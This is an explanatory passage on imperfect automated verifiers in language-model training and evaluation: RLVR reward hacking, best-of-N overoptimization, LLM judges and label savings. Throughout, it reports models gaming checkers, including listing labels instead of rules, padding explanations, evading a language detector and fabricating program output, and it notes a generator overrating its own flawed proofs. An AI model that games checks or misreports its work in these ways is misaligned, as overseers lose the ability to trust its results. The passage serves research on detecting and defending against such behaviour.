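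Even a low cheating rate doesn't make the verifier reliable. An average of 0.8 percent over 25 scenarios could mean that the model cheated in one run in five in a single scenario and never in the others. The measured rate also leaves out cheating that nobody detects. For this reason, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats the results as lower bounds when it reports on cheating that a language model found in its own evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute also warns that the harm could grow even if the rate stays the same, because more capable models may find methods that do more damage and are harder to notice.

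Reinforcement learning can also raise the rate of cheating. A model that cheats in 0.8 percent of its attempts will cheat about 80 times in 10,000, and each cheat that passes the tests receives the same reward as an honest solution.

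## Training a model against a fixed checker

If a checker doesn't test part of a task, a model can skip that part and still earn the full reward, without tampering with the checker or finding its hidden answers. *Reward hacking* is any way of earning a verifier's approval without doing the intended task. It is a particular risk in *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which trains a model on an automatic checker's verdicts, because training makes whatever the checker accepts more common.

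Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, studied this with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and says which trains go east and which go west. The model has to find a rule that explains the directions. Suppose train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer, in the logic language of the puzzles, is

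```
eastbound(T) :- has_car(T, C), car_color(C, red).
```

This means that a train T goes east if it has a car C and that car is red. But the model could also just repeat the labels:

```
eastbound(train0).
westbound(train1).
```

The instructions require a general pattern, so this answer is wrong. The checker still accepts it because the only test is whether the answer gives each listed train the right direction. A leap-year function that hard-codes the answers for the test years passes its tests for the same reason.

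To catch such answers, Helff and colleagues added a second check that renames the objects. For example, train0 becomes t1, but its car stays red. The rule about red cars still works, but the list of names fails because no train is called train0 any more. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The second check also has a gap. A model could list a full description of each eastbound train instead of its name, and that list would pass both checks as long as no westbound train fitted any of the descriptions.

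### Which models took the shortcut

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles at 20 levels of difficulty. Across all models, Helff and colleagues counted 40 shortcuts in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. Some shortcuts were plain lists. Others looked like general rules but named particular cars, so a person skimming the answers could easily have missed them.

These are the results for some of the models on the 250 hardest puzzles. The last column is the first check's false-accept rate, calculated from the other two:

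| Model | Solved with a real rule | Shortcuts | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 1% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 42% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 9% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 3% | 184 | 76% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0% |

The same checker's false-accept rate ranged from 0 to 76 percent. GPT-5 took almost no shortcuts and the much weaker GPT-5 Nano took the most, so the rate did not simply rise with capability. But when GPT-5 Mini reasoned with more effort, it solved more puzzles properly and also took more shortcuts. Over all 1,000 puzzles, it took 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

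GPT-5 Nano produced nearly three quarters of the shortcuts, so the totals by difficulty mostly reflect one weak model. But GPT-5 Mini shows the same pattern, taking only one shortcut in levels 1 to 10 at high effort.

None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR, such as GPT-4o and Ministral, took any shortcuts. This suggests that RLVR causes the shortcuts, but OpenAI does not publish its training methods, so Helff and colleagues could only presume how its models were trained. Two OLMo models trained with RLVR also took no shortcuts, so RLVR does not always lead to them. OLMo-3.1, which had more of the same training as OLMo-3 32B, took 13.

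A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on the puzzles and changed only the checker. With the original checker as the reward, the scores under both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the original score kept climbing while the score with renamed trains levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, out of a maximum reward of 10. With the renaming check as the reward, the two scores stayed together throughout.

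So a gap in the checker is enough to produce reward hacking, at least in one small model on one kind of puzzle. Helff and colleagues leave open whether this extends to other kinds of reasoning. The second run is weaker evidence that renaming solves the problem, because the renaming check both supplied the reward and measured success, as the Qwen team's monitor did. The check would have missed any shortcut that survives renaming.

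### How selection makes rare errors common

When correct answers are rare, even a checker with a low false-accept rate can accept mostly wrong ones. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a checker that accepts every correct answer and 1 percent of wrong ones will accept about ten wrong answers for each correct one.

Training then builds on the accepted answers. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, describe the usual method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt's reward rᵢ with the rest of the group. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the result is the attempt's *advantage*:

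Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

A positive advantage makes similar attempts more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If seven of eight attempts fail honestly and the checker accepts one that uses a shortcut, the average reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The shortcut then has an advantage of 2.65, and each honest failure has −0.38. On an easy task where honest attempts also pass, they get the same advantage as the shortcut. This may be why the shortcuts in the train puzzles were mostly on hard levels.

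If the model can use the same shortcut on other tasks, the false-accept rate rises above the 1 percent measured before training, because a growing share of the model's wrong answers are the kind the checker accepts.

### Choosing the best of 100 answers

Selection has similar effects without training. In *best-of-N selection*, a model produces N answers and a checker picks the one with the highest score. In *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) work out how much this helps when the checker is imperfect.

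Let G be an answer's true quality and P the checker's score. Assume that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is ρ. Then

G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where Z is the part of the quality that the checker cannot see. Choosing the highest P does nothing to Z, which is still 0 on average. The expected quality of the chosen answer is therefore

ρ × (expected highest P among N answers)

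The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing from 100 answers with a perfect checker (ρ = 1) therefore raises quality by 2.5 standard deviations, while a checker with ρ = 0.5 raises it by only 1.25. The imperfect checker would need about two million answers to reach 2.5.

In this model, more answers always help, though only slowly. Real selection can do worse because a correlation of 0.5 over all answers need not hold among the highest-scoring ones. For example, if good essays tend to be longer, a grader who counts words will do better than chance on ordinary essays, but the top-scoring essay out of a million may be long without being good.

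Reddy and Karmakar saw such a decline in a small experiment with programs built from six operations, such as "add 1" and "square". A program's true score was the share of eight test cases it passed. When they selected programs by running them, the true score rose from 0.079 for a single random program to 0.831 for the best of 2,048. When they selected programs with a learned checker that used only a program's operations, their order and the program's length, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and then fell to 0.104 at 2,048, hardly better than a random pick. In a larger set of programs, the true score levelled off but did not fall.

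### The overoptimization curves of 2022

The best-known measurements of this decline come from before RLVR was common. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied reward models, which learn to predict what answers people prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, then optimized a text generator against each proxy. As optimization went on, the proxy's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. They called this *overoptimization*.

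For best-of-N selection, the gold score R followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the generator would normally write. The constant α describes how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how quickly the improvement fades. The gold score is highest at d = α/(2β), and by d = α/β the whole gain has disappeared. Because d grows very slowly, from 1.9 for the best of 100 answers to 3.2 for the best of 60,000, moderate selection can be safe. Larger proxies also had a smaller β, so they could be optimized further before the gold score began to fall.

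Gao and colleagues also compared generators with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same d for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The more capable generator did not exploit the checker more in that experiment, but two models from 2022 are not enough to establish a general rule.

They concluded that independent, normally distributed noise could not explain the fall, because the true score would keep rising under such noise. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) confirmed that real scores can depart from a normal distribution, particularly among the extreme scores that selection picks out. It also found that the best gain in true score grew slowly with the proxy's training data, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises that square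 root by only about 40 percent.

### Random errors mostly slow training

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) nevertheless found, in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, that training can tolerate a checker that is often wrong. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems and, with probability p, reversed every test result for a whole group of attempts at a problem. At p = 20 percent, the trained model's true score was within one percentage point of its score with unaltered results, although the uncertainty allowed for a loss of up to 2.9 points. At 30 percent it lost about two points, and at 40 percent it did much worse.

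The formula for the advantage explains this. Reversing all the results in a group turns each advantage A into −A. On average, training therefore receives

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A

At p = 20 percent, the average training update is 60 percent as strong as it should be but still in the right direction. How the errors are distributed also matters. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the results of just 10 percent of individual attempts, the best score fell from 90.0 to 86.4 percent.

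If a checker accepts correct answers at rate t and wrong ones at rate f, a correct answer earns t − f more reward on average than a wrong one. Gupta and Joshi explain that as long as t is greater than f, training still moves the model toward correct answers, only more slowly. But this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is correct. Plesner and colleagues drew the checker's errors at random each time, so the model could not learn to cause them. They note that they did not test persistent blind spots.

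### Systematic errors can be much worse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of checker errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error *random* if it doesn't depend on the content of the question or answer, except for whether the answer is correct. An error is *systematic* if it does depend on the content, so that a model can learn to trigger or avoid it.

Gupta and Joshi trained two small models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the right answer is easy to calculate, they could build errors into the checker and still measure true performance. Random errors only delayed learning. But when the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word, accuracy reached 64.3 percent for "Certainly" and 0.6 percent for "python", compared with 85.6 percent with a correct checker.

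Both words earned the same reward, but they led to different behaviour. A model can begin with "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly. When the models used "python", they wrote a program they could not run and made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measured this difference by averaging the advantages, under a correct checker, of all the answers that contained the word. If the average was positive, accuracy levelled off too early, because every answer soon earned full reward and left nothing to learn from. If it was negative and the word was common from the start, training taught the model to do sums badly. Rare words with a negative average tended to disappear.

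A checker's initial false-accept rate is a poor guide to how much it will harm training. In one test, Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or slightly too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker had a lower initial false-accept rate, but training with it turned out worse. They suggest that it pushed the models to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

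Systematically rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model switched to Chinese and then learned to do the sums. The OLMo model learned to write answers whose language the detector misidentified.

### A task where the true score is known exactly

For most tasks outside mathematics and code, nobody can calculate the true score, so it is hard to tell how much damage a bad checker has done. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the true score can be calculated. Models had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action by an AI agent. The policy's decisions depend on ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role, which can combine in 124,416 ways. A program can check them all to find exactly which features determined a decision. The true score is highest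 when an explanation cites those features and no others.

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with the exact checker and with various flawed ones. The model's true score before this training was 0.731. Where there are two scores, they come from two runs:

| Flaw in the checker | True score after training |
|---|---|
| None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule of the policy is missing | 0.875, 0.840 |
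| Ignores the reasons and checks only the decision | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Does not penalize irrelevant features | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last checker tested whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding irrelevant features to a sufficient set cannot make it insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three would have been enough. In the first run, the checker gave the trained model a score of 0.940, while the true score was 0.667.

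The checker that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. Nearly every attempt stated the right decision, so in most groups all the rewards were equal and the advantages were zero. The model learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The checker with the missing rule did no harm because it still ranked good explanations above bad ones, even though its scores were inaccurate.

The 15 percent noise did more harm than the 20 percent noise in the Python experiment, but the two figures measure different things. The 15 percent is the chance of misreading each feature, so with ten features, about 80 percent of the explanations have at least one feature misread.

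Arunkumar and colleagues also asked whether they could have predicted these outcomes. They gave each checker pairs of explanations and measured how often it ranked the worse one higher and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements, together with a short trial run to see how often the rewards were all equal, predicted the kind of outcome training would have. Among checkers with the same rate of ranking errors, those that scored too high did the most harm.

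The amount of damage was harder to predict. Training against the padding checker lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original set-up, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 points in ten runs with different software and settings. None of the models had more than 4 billion parameters.

### When leaky tests do little harm

Flaws that researchers plant may be easier to exploit than those in real test suites. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied naturally occurring flaws, and published the main predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained two sets of models on the same 250 Python tasks, rewarding one set using the original tests (about three per task) and the other using separate tests (about 105 per task).

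The original tests accepted many more wrong programs and gave 8.37 percentage points more reward. But on new tasks, the models trained on them scored only 0.20 points lower than the other models, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set did not measurably grow during training.

Zhang checked all 2,821 of these programs from the main model and found that about half were wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the larger test set or its time limits. The 55 programs in the largest recurring group of wrong programs were all different, and the models had made the same kinds of mistake before training. Training seems to have rewarded existing mistakes without teaching the models to exploit the tests. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, far less than leading developers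 use.

These errors were systematic, because the same wrong program passes the same tests every time. So whether errors are random or systematic does not fully explain why some studies find serious harm and others do not. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) propose in *Wrong the Same Way* that the number of tasks sharing an error also matters.

In one experiment, a tiny model was trained on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. In one version, every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, and in the other, the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64. The checker's error rate was the same in both. Before training, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5 percent when the wrong answers were all different, but when they were the same, the average was 16 percent. A model that learns to give a wrong answer to one problem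 becomes more likely to give it to others. If the checker rejects that answer on the other problems, training on them makes it less likely again, but if the checker accepts it everywhere, training on each problem makes it more likely on the rest.

When all the problems shared the wrong answer, the final share varied from 2 to 56 percent between runs, so the average of 16 percent is not very informative. But the effect disappeared when Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, as their explanation predicts. Their explanation also fits the larger experiments, where listing the labels works on every train puzzle but a wrong Python program for one task is usually no use for another.

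### What the training record cannot reveal

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that reward hacking does not, in general, leave a trace in the reward, which developers usually watch during training. Two situations can have the same model and the same checker, with every accepted answer correct in the first and some accepted answers wrong in the second. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so training goes the same way and produces the same record. Any alarm based only on that record will therefore go off equally often in both situations.

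This holds however detailed the record is, and collecting more verdicts from the same checker does not help. But reward hacking can still be detected using information that the verdicts do not contain. That information can come from someone who reads the answers and knows what a correct one looks like, or from a second check like the one that renamed the trains.

Moya and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small language model that had to replace digits according to a set of rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two right and the rest wrong. Before RLVR began, they had shown the model examples of copying the hint, so hacking was almost certain. After training, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of the answers, but only 2.2 percent were correct.

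They then audited a random quarter of the accepted answers and added a correction to the training that made the wrong answers they found less likely, without directly raising or lowering the checker's acceptance rate. With this correction, 95.2 percent of the answers were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised this only to 97.2 percent. However, the audits were always right, which is hard to guarantee on a task that people struggle to judge.

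### Testing and repairing the checker

A checker's errors are much easier to find before training than after. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, looks for them before training by fuzzing, a standard way of testing software with large numbers of unusual inputs. The method generates many kinds of wrong answers and records which ones the checker accepts. In a test on deliberately faulty checkers, the one for mathematics accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a clearly marked final answer reduced this to 28, and comparing numbers more strictly reduced it to zero.

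A low false-accept rate can be misleading, though. Ray also tried three existing open-source checkers, and one accepted none of 80 wrong answers because it could not parse any of them. Another had no false accepts but handled fewer formats than a competing checker. Making a checker stricter can cause it to reject more correct answers, and the model being trained then gets no reward for them.

Fuzzing finds only the kinds of error that somebody thought to generate. Zhang's audit instead used the model's own mistakes. Zhang collected 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger test set. These counts predicted well which tasks would reward wrong programs during training. On the tasks the audit flagged, 46 percent of rewarded programs failed the larger test set, compared with 2 percent on the others. According to Gupta and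 Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removes about half of these false accepts.

This kind of audit can also show which errors to fix first. In the multiplication experiment, repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 percentage points. Li and colleagues recommend starting with mistakes the model already makes on many tasks.

Occasional correct verdicts can help a lot during training. When Egashira and colleagues used a correct checker on one step in ten, the models that would have stopped improving too early mostly recovered. To prevent the collapse with "python", they needed the correct checker on every second step. Even then, the models generally kept using the trigger words, but they learned to combine them with correct sums.

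Another option is to keep retraining the checker. Reddy and Karmakar did this with a learned checker for programs and, unlike the Qwen team, included a run in which the checker stayed fixed. In that run, the checker's scores rose while the true score fell by 90 percent. When they kept retraining the checker on the results of running a 10 percent sample of the programs, the true score ended up six times as high. Retraining it on a language model's verdicts, at the same cost, worked less well. So retraining a checker can help, but the benefit depends heavily on whether the new information is correct.

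Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that had tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on a single task or a few models. Most of these defences also need a trustworthy verdict on at least some of the answers. Running a program on more inputs may provide that verdict. An essay or a research plan cannot be run, and developers often ask another language model to judge it.

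## One language model checking stronger ones

A language model acting as a verifier usually reads a question and a proposed answer, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. It does not see the correct answer. The cleanest test of whether such a verifier has independence of capability is to keep it fixed and give it answers from weaker and stronger models that have never trained against it.

### Fifteen models grade one another

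Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, ran this test with GPT-4o and 14 open models of 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 4,444 questions from 12 benchmarks and graded answers from all 15 models, including its own. About half the questions were mathematical, and the rest tested knowledge or reasoning about short texts. An answer counted as correct if its final result matched the answer key.

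Strong models mostly fail on hard questions, which could make their mistakes look harder to detect than they are. Zhou and colleagues therefore had each model answer each question 64 times and measured false-accept rates only on questions that every model got wrong at least once.

The true-accept rate started mostly above 70 percent and rose gradually towards 100 percent as the generators got stronger. The false-accept rate rose much more. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 32 percent of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but 83 percent of those by Qwen3-32B, a newer model that is better at mathematics than the verifier. Nearly all the verifiers showed this pattern on all three kinds of question.

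The pattern also held with two other prompts and with a 235-billion-parameter verifier. Two models that reason at length before giving a verdict accepted more of the stronger generators' mistakes too, though the increase was smaller.

Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the effect. If the key is wrong, a strong model's correct answer counts as a mistake, and a verifier that rightly accepts it appears to have been fooled. But Zhou and colleagues also found direct evidence that strong models make more convincing mistakes.

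### Why a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot

In one of the questions, two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the task is to find the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both numbers are odd, which happens in 25 of the 36 cases, or if both are 2, which happens in one. The probability is therefore 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly and wrote that a 2 and an odd prime give an odd sum. It then added those cases to the total anyway and concluded that the sum is always even. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, detected the contradiction, calculated 13/18 itself and rejected the answer. GPT-4o omitted the case where both people pick 2 and got 25/36. The rest of its solution was consistent, and Qwen2.5-72B accepted it as correct throughout, even though it could solve the problem itself.

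To see whether this was typical, Zhou and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1-mini, search 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, meaning contradictions, basic mistakes in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. The stronger the generator, the fewer of its wrong answers contained such errors. A verifier that relies on surface errors will miss more of a strong model's mistakes, even if nobody is trying to deceive it.

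### What an acceptance is worth

As noted earlier, accepted answers can get better even while the verifier gets worse. This example, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how much the verifier still contributes:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right before checking | 50% | 80% |
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20% | 60% |
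| Accepted answers that are right | 80% | 86% |
| Gain from checking | 30 points | 6 points |

Out of 100 answers by the stronger generator, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The verifier accepts 76 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, so 86 percent of the answers it accepts (76 of 88) are right.

Some of the fall from 30 points to 6 would have happened anyway, because a better generator leaves less to correct. If the accept rates had stayed at 80 and 20 percent, 94 percent of the stronger generator's accepted answers would have been right, a gain of 14 points. So the better generator accounts for 16 points of the fall, and the change in the accept rates accounts for the other 8.

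Odds separate the two effects. If t and f are again the true-accept and false-accept rates, then

odds of being right after acceptance = odds before × t/f

In the invented example, t/f falls from 4 to about 1.6. Since t is at most 1, t/f for Qwen2.5-72B was at most 1/0.32, or 3.1, on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B and 1/0.83, or 1.2, on those by Qwen3-32B. Its acceptance of the stronger model's solution was therefore almost no evidence that the solution was correct. A rejection can still be useful, since two thirds of the stronger generator's rejected answers in the invented example are wrong.

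### When a stronger verifier helps

Averaged over all questions, models that were better at solving problems were also better at checking them, but how much a better verifier helped depended on the difficulty of the question. Zhou and colleagues used *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so guessing scores 50 percent. Balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's own ability on questions of medium difficulty, but levelled off at around 65 percent on hard mathematics.

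One reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. On hard problems their own solutions are often wrong, so they reject correct answers. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39 percent of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections on hard problems.

This habit can make a verifier worse than random guessing, which has a balanced accuracy of 50 percent. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier settles on a wrong one. It will accept that option and reject both the right one and the other wrong one, for a balanced accuracy of 25 percent. Verifiers did score below 50 percent on the hardest text-reasoning questions, many of which had three or four options.

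Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B as filters for other models' answers. GPT-4o had only a small advantage on very easy problems, very hard problems and answers from strong generators. Neither verifier helped much in these cases, and with strong generators the gain never exceeded about 10 points. On the text-reasoning questions, GPT-4o even accepted more of the strongest generator's wrong answers than Qwen2.5-7B did.

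It can therefore make sense to use a weaker generator whose mistakes are easier to catch. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was right 10.3 percentage points more often than Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference was 2.5 points. Someone with a good verifier gains little reliability from the larger model on such problems, though on hard ones the weaker model may produce no answers worth accepting.

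### The generation-verification gap

In research on self-improvement, where models train on their own best answers, the gain from checking is called the *generation-verification gap*. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the accuracy of a generator's answers after a verifier has filtered them, minus their accuracy before. If three of five answers are right and the verifier keeps two right answers and one wrong one, accuracy rises from 60 to 66.7 percent, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

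Song and colleagues measured the gap for every pairing of four Qwen-2 models on grade-school mathematics. The verifier scored each answer from 1 to 10, and a threshold determined which answers to keep. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Generator | 0.5B verifier | 1.5B verifier | 7B verifier | 72B verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5B | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
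| 7B | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

The gap widens as the verifier gets larger and mostly narrows as the generator gets larger. Song and colleagues attribute the narrowing to errors that are harder to detect. The table alone cannot establish this, because a stronger generator also leaves fewer errors to remove. The accept rates that Zhou and colleagues measured are better evidence for this explanation. But a lack of errors cannot explain the negative numbers, such as the 3-point drop in accuracy when the smallest model filtered the largest model's answers.

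Even when a problem is easy to check in principle, a language model may gain nothing from checking its own answers. Song and colleagues gave the models 288 sudokus on a 4 × 4 grid. A short program can check a completed grid, yet the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained nothing from checking their solutions. The largest one solved only 8.8 percent of the puzzles, but filtering its answers with its own checks raised this to about 26 percent. The fact that checking is easier than solving helps only if the verifier can carry out the check, and a language model reading a grid may fail to. Where a program can do the checking, it is the better choice.

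### Recognizing facts and recalling them

Checking a factual answer seems unlikely to be easier than giving one, because both depend on whether the model has learned the fact, such as a country's capital. In experiments by Song and colleagues, the Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5 and 41 percent of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and having them filter their own answers changed these scores by less than one percentage point.

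Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and trained eight open models on ten differently worded statements of each. All the models learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce it. At some points in training, they recognized the right answer at rates well above chance but could hardly produce it at all. They also kept the ability to recognize answers for longer than the ability to produce them when training moved on to unrelated facts.

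Frontier models behaved similarly on real facts. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50 percent of the time, but accepted 80 percent of correct scores and rejected 88 percent of wrong ones. If it were shown one correct and one wrong score for the same game, and its two verdicts were independent, it would accept the correct score and reject the wrong one about 70 percent of the time (0.80 × 0.88).

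The two findings are compatible. Davidson and colleagues gave the models wrong answers from elsewhere, while Song and colleagues had models check their own answers. A model's own wrong answers are harder for it to reject because it already found them plausible. Song and colleagues also used older models that had no further training after learning to predict text. For a weak verifier facing a stronger generator, the favourable result applies to facts that the verifier has half learned. It can neither recall nor recognize a fact it has never come across. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 never became reliable at recalling or recognizing winning lottery numbers, which few people write about.

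Facts that change are another weak point. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models to replace an old answer with a new one, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one as well, which the researchers call a "multi-verse" state. It also appears in frontier models. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song for a given place in the charts if the song had held that place a week earlier or later. Such a verifier is therefore likely to accept outdated information from a generator.

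Small, cheap models are natural candidates for verifiers, and developers often make them by *distillation*, which means training them to imitate a larger model. Davidson and colleagues found that distillation preserved the ability to accept correct statements better than the ability to reject false ones. A distilled verifier may therefore have a higher false-accept rate than its performance on correct answers suggests.

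### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge that is often wrong about single answers could still help estimate how good a model is on average. Suppose a judge approves 85 percent of a new model's 10,000 answers. People grade 500 of them and approve 78 percent, while the judge approves 84 percent of the same 500. The judge's approval rate is about 6 points too high, so the corrected estimate is 79 percent. This method gives the right result on average, however biased the judge is, and it may need far fewer human labels than grading by people alone.

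Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on the savings. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, each human label can do the work of at most

1/(1 − ρ²)

labels. They then showed that ρ² is at most 1/2 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model is right. The factor is then at most 2. A judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates can therefore save at most half of the human labels, no matter how the correction is done, as long as the answers for labelling are drawn at random and the method doesn't favour any result.

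A judge can have a high agreement rate and still save no human labels. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time. A judge that approves every answer agrees with the truth 90 percent of the time, but its verdicts contain no information. The best possible judge with the same agreement rate rejects every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. Its ρ² is 0.44, so 1,000 human labels combined with its verdicts give as precise an estimate as 1,800 human labels alone.

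The verifier in the invented example above does worse. With the weaker generator, 1,000 labels plus the verifier would be as useful as about 1,560 labels alone, and with the stronger one, about 1,230. In the second case the verifier is right 84 percent of the time and the generator only 80 percent, so the theorem doesn't apply. A verifier that is slightly more accurate than the generator therefore doesn't guarantee large savings in labels.

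Using the judge without any correction can be much worse. Suppose a judge's answers to true-or-false questions serve as the answer key, and the models it grades correctly answer every question the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. A model loses a point for each of those extra correct answers, so the best model ranks last. Real models don't improve so neatly, but Dorner and colleagues found that rankings of the ten best models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed a great deal when Llama-3-70B provided the answer key, although it was right 79 percent of the time.

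On MMLU and on a benchmark of chatbot conversations, the possible savings were usually well below the limit. With yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge express degrees of confidence helped a little but did not change the result for the strongest models.

The theorem is about average scores, so it does not rule out a weaker verifier certifying a particular answer. It also depends on the judge making at least as many mistakes as the model. If the judge makes only a fraction ε as many, the limit for the correction method rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth of the model's errors could reduce the number of labels needed by up to a factor of 20. This can happen when checking is much easier than solving. For example, checking a factorization by multiplying the factors produces no mistakes, so the theorem places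 no limit on it. But if a judge makes more errors as the generator becomes more capable, human labels remain necessary when people most want to replace them.

### Training the verifier along with the generator

If a fixed verifier falls behind, developers can try to improve it at the same pace as the generator. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this for mathematical proofs written in ordinary language, which a Lean kernel cannot check. Experts first scored AI-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed) (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). DeepSeek then trained a verifier to list a proof's faults and predict its score, giving it a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the expert's score.

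A verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof a low score while citing faults that did not exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, on experts' ratings of the verifier's reports, to check whether the faults are real and justify the score. After they added its rating to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. However, the meta-verifier also measured that quality, so the verifier was graded by the same model that had supplied part of its reward.

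Next they trained a generator on the verifier's scores. When they simply asked it to write a proof and assess it, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier could easily find flaws. So they also rewarded honest self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

The self-assessment earns points for matching the verifier's score and for describing real faults. A worthless proof with a self-assessment that rates it perfect earns 0. The same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24, and a perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The generator scores highest by finding and fixing mistakes before it submits the proof.

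As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for the verifier to find and for experts to label. Shao and colleagues replaced the experts with a procedure that relies on repetition:

1. The verifier examines the same proof many times.
2. Whenever it reports a fault, the meta-verifier checks the report several times and decides by majority.
3. If enough of the reports with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score.
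4. If no reported fault holds up, the proof gets a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are thrown away.

The verifier then trained on these labels. The procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training, and Shao and colleagues report that, in spot checks, these labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

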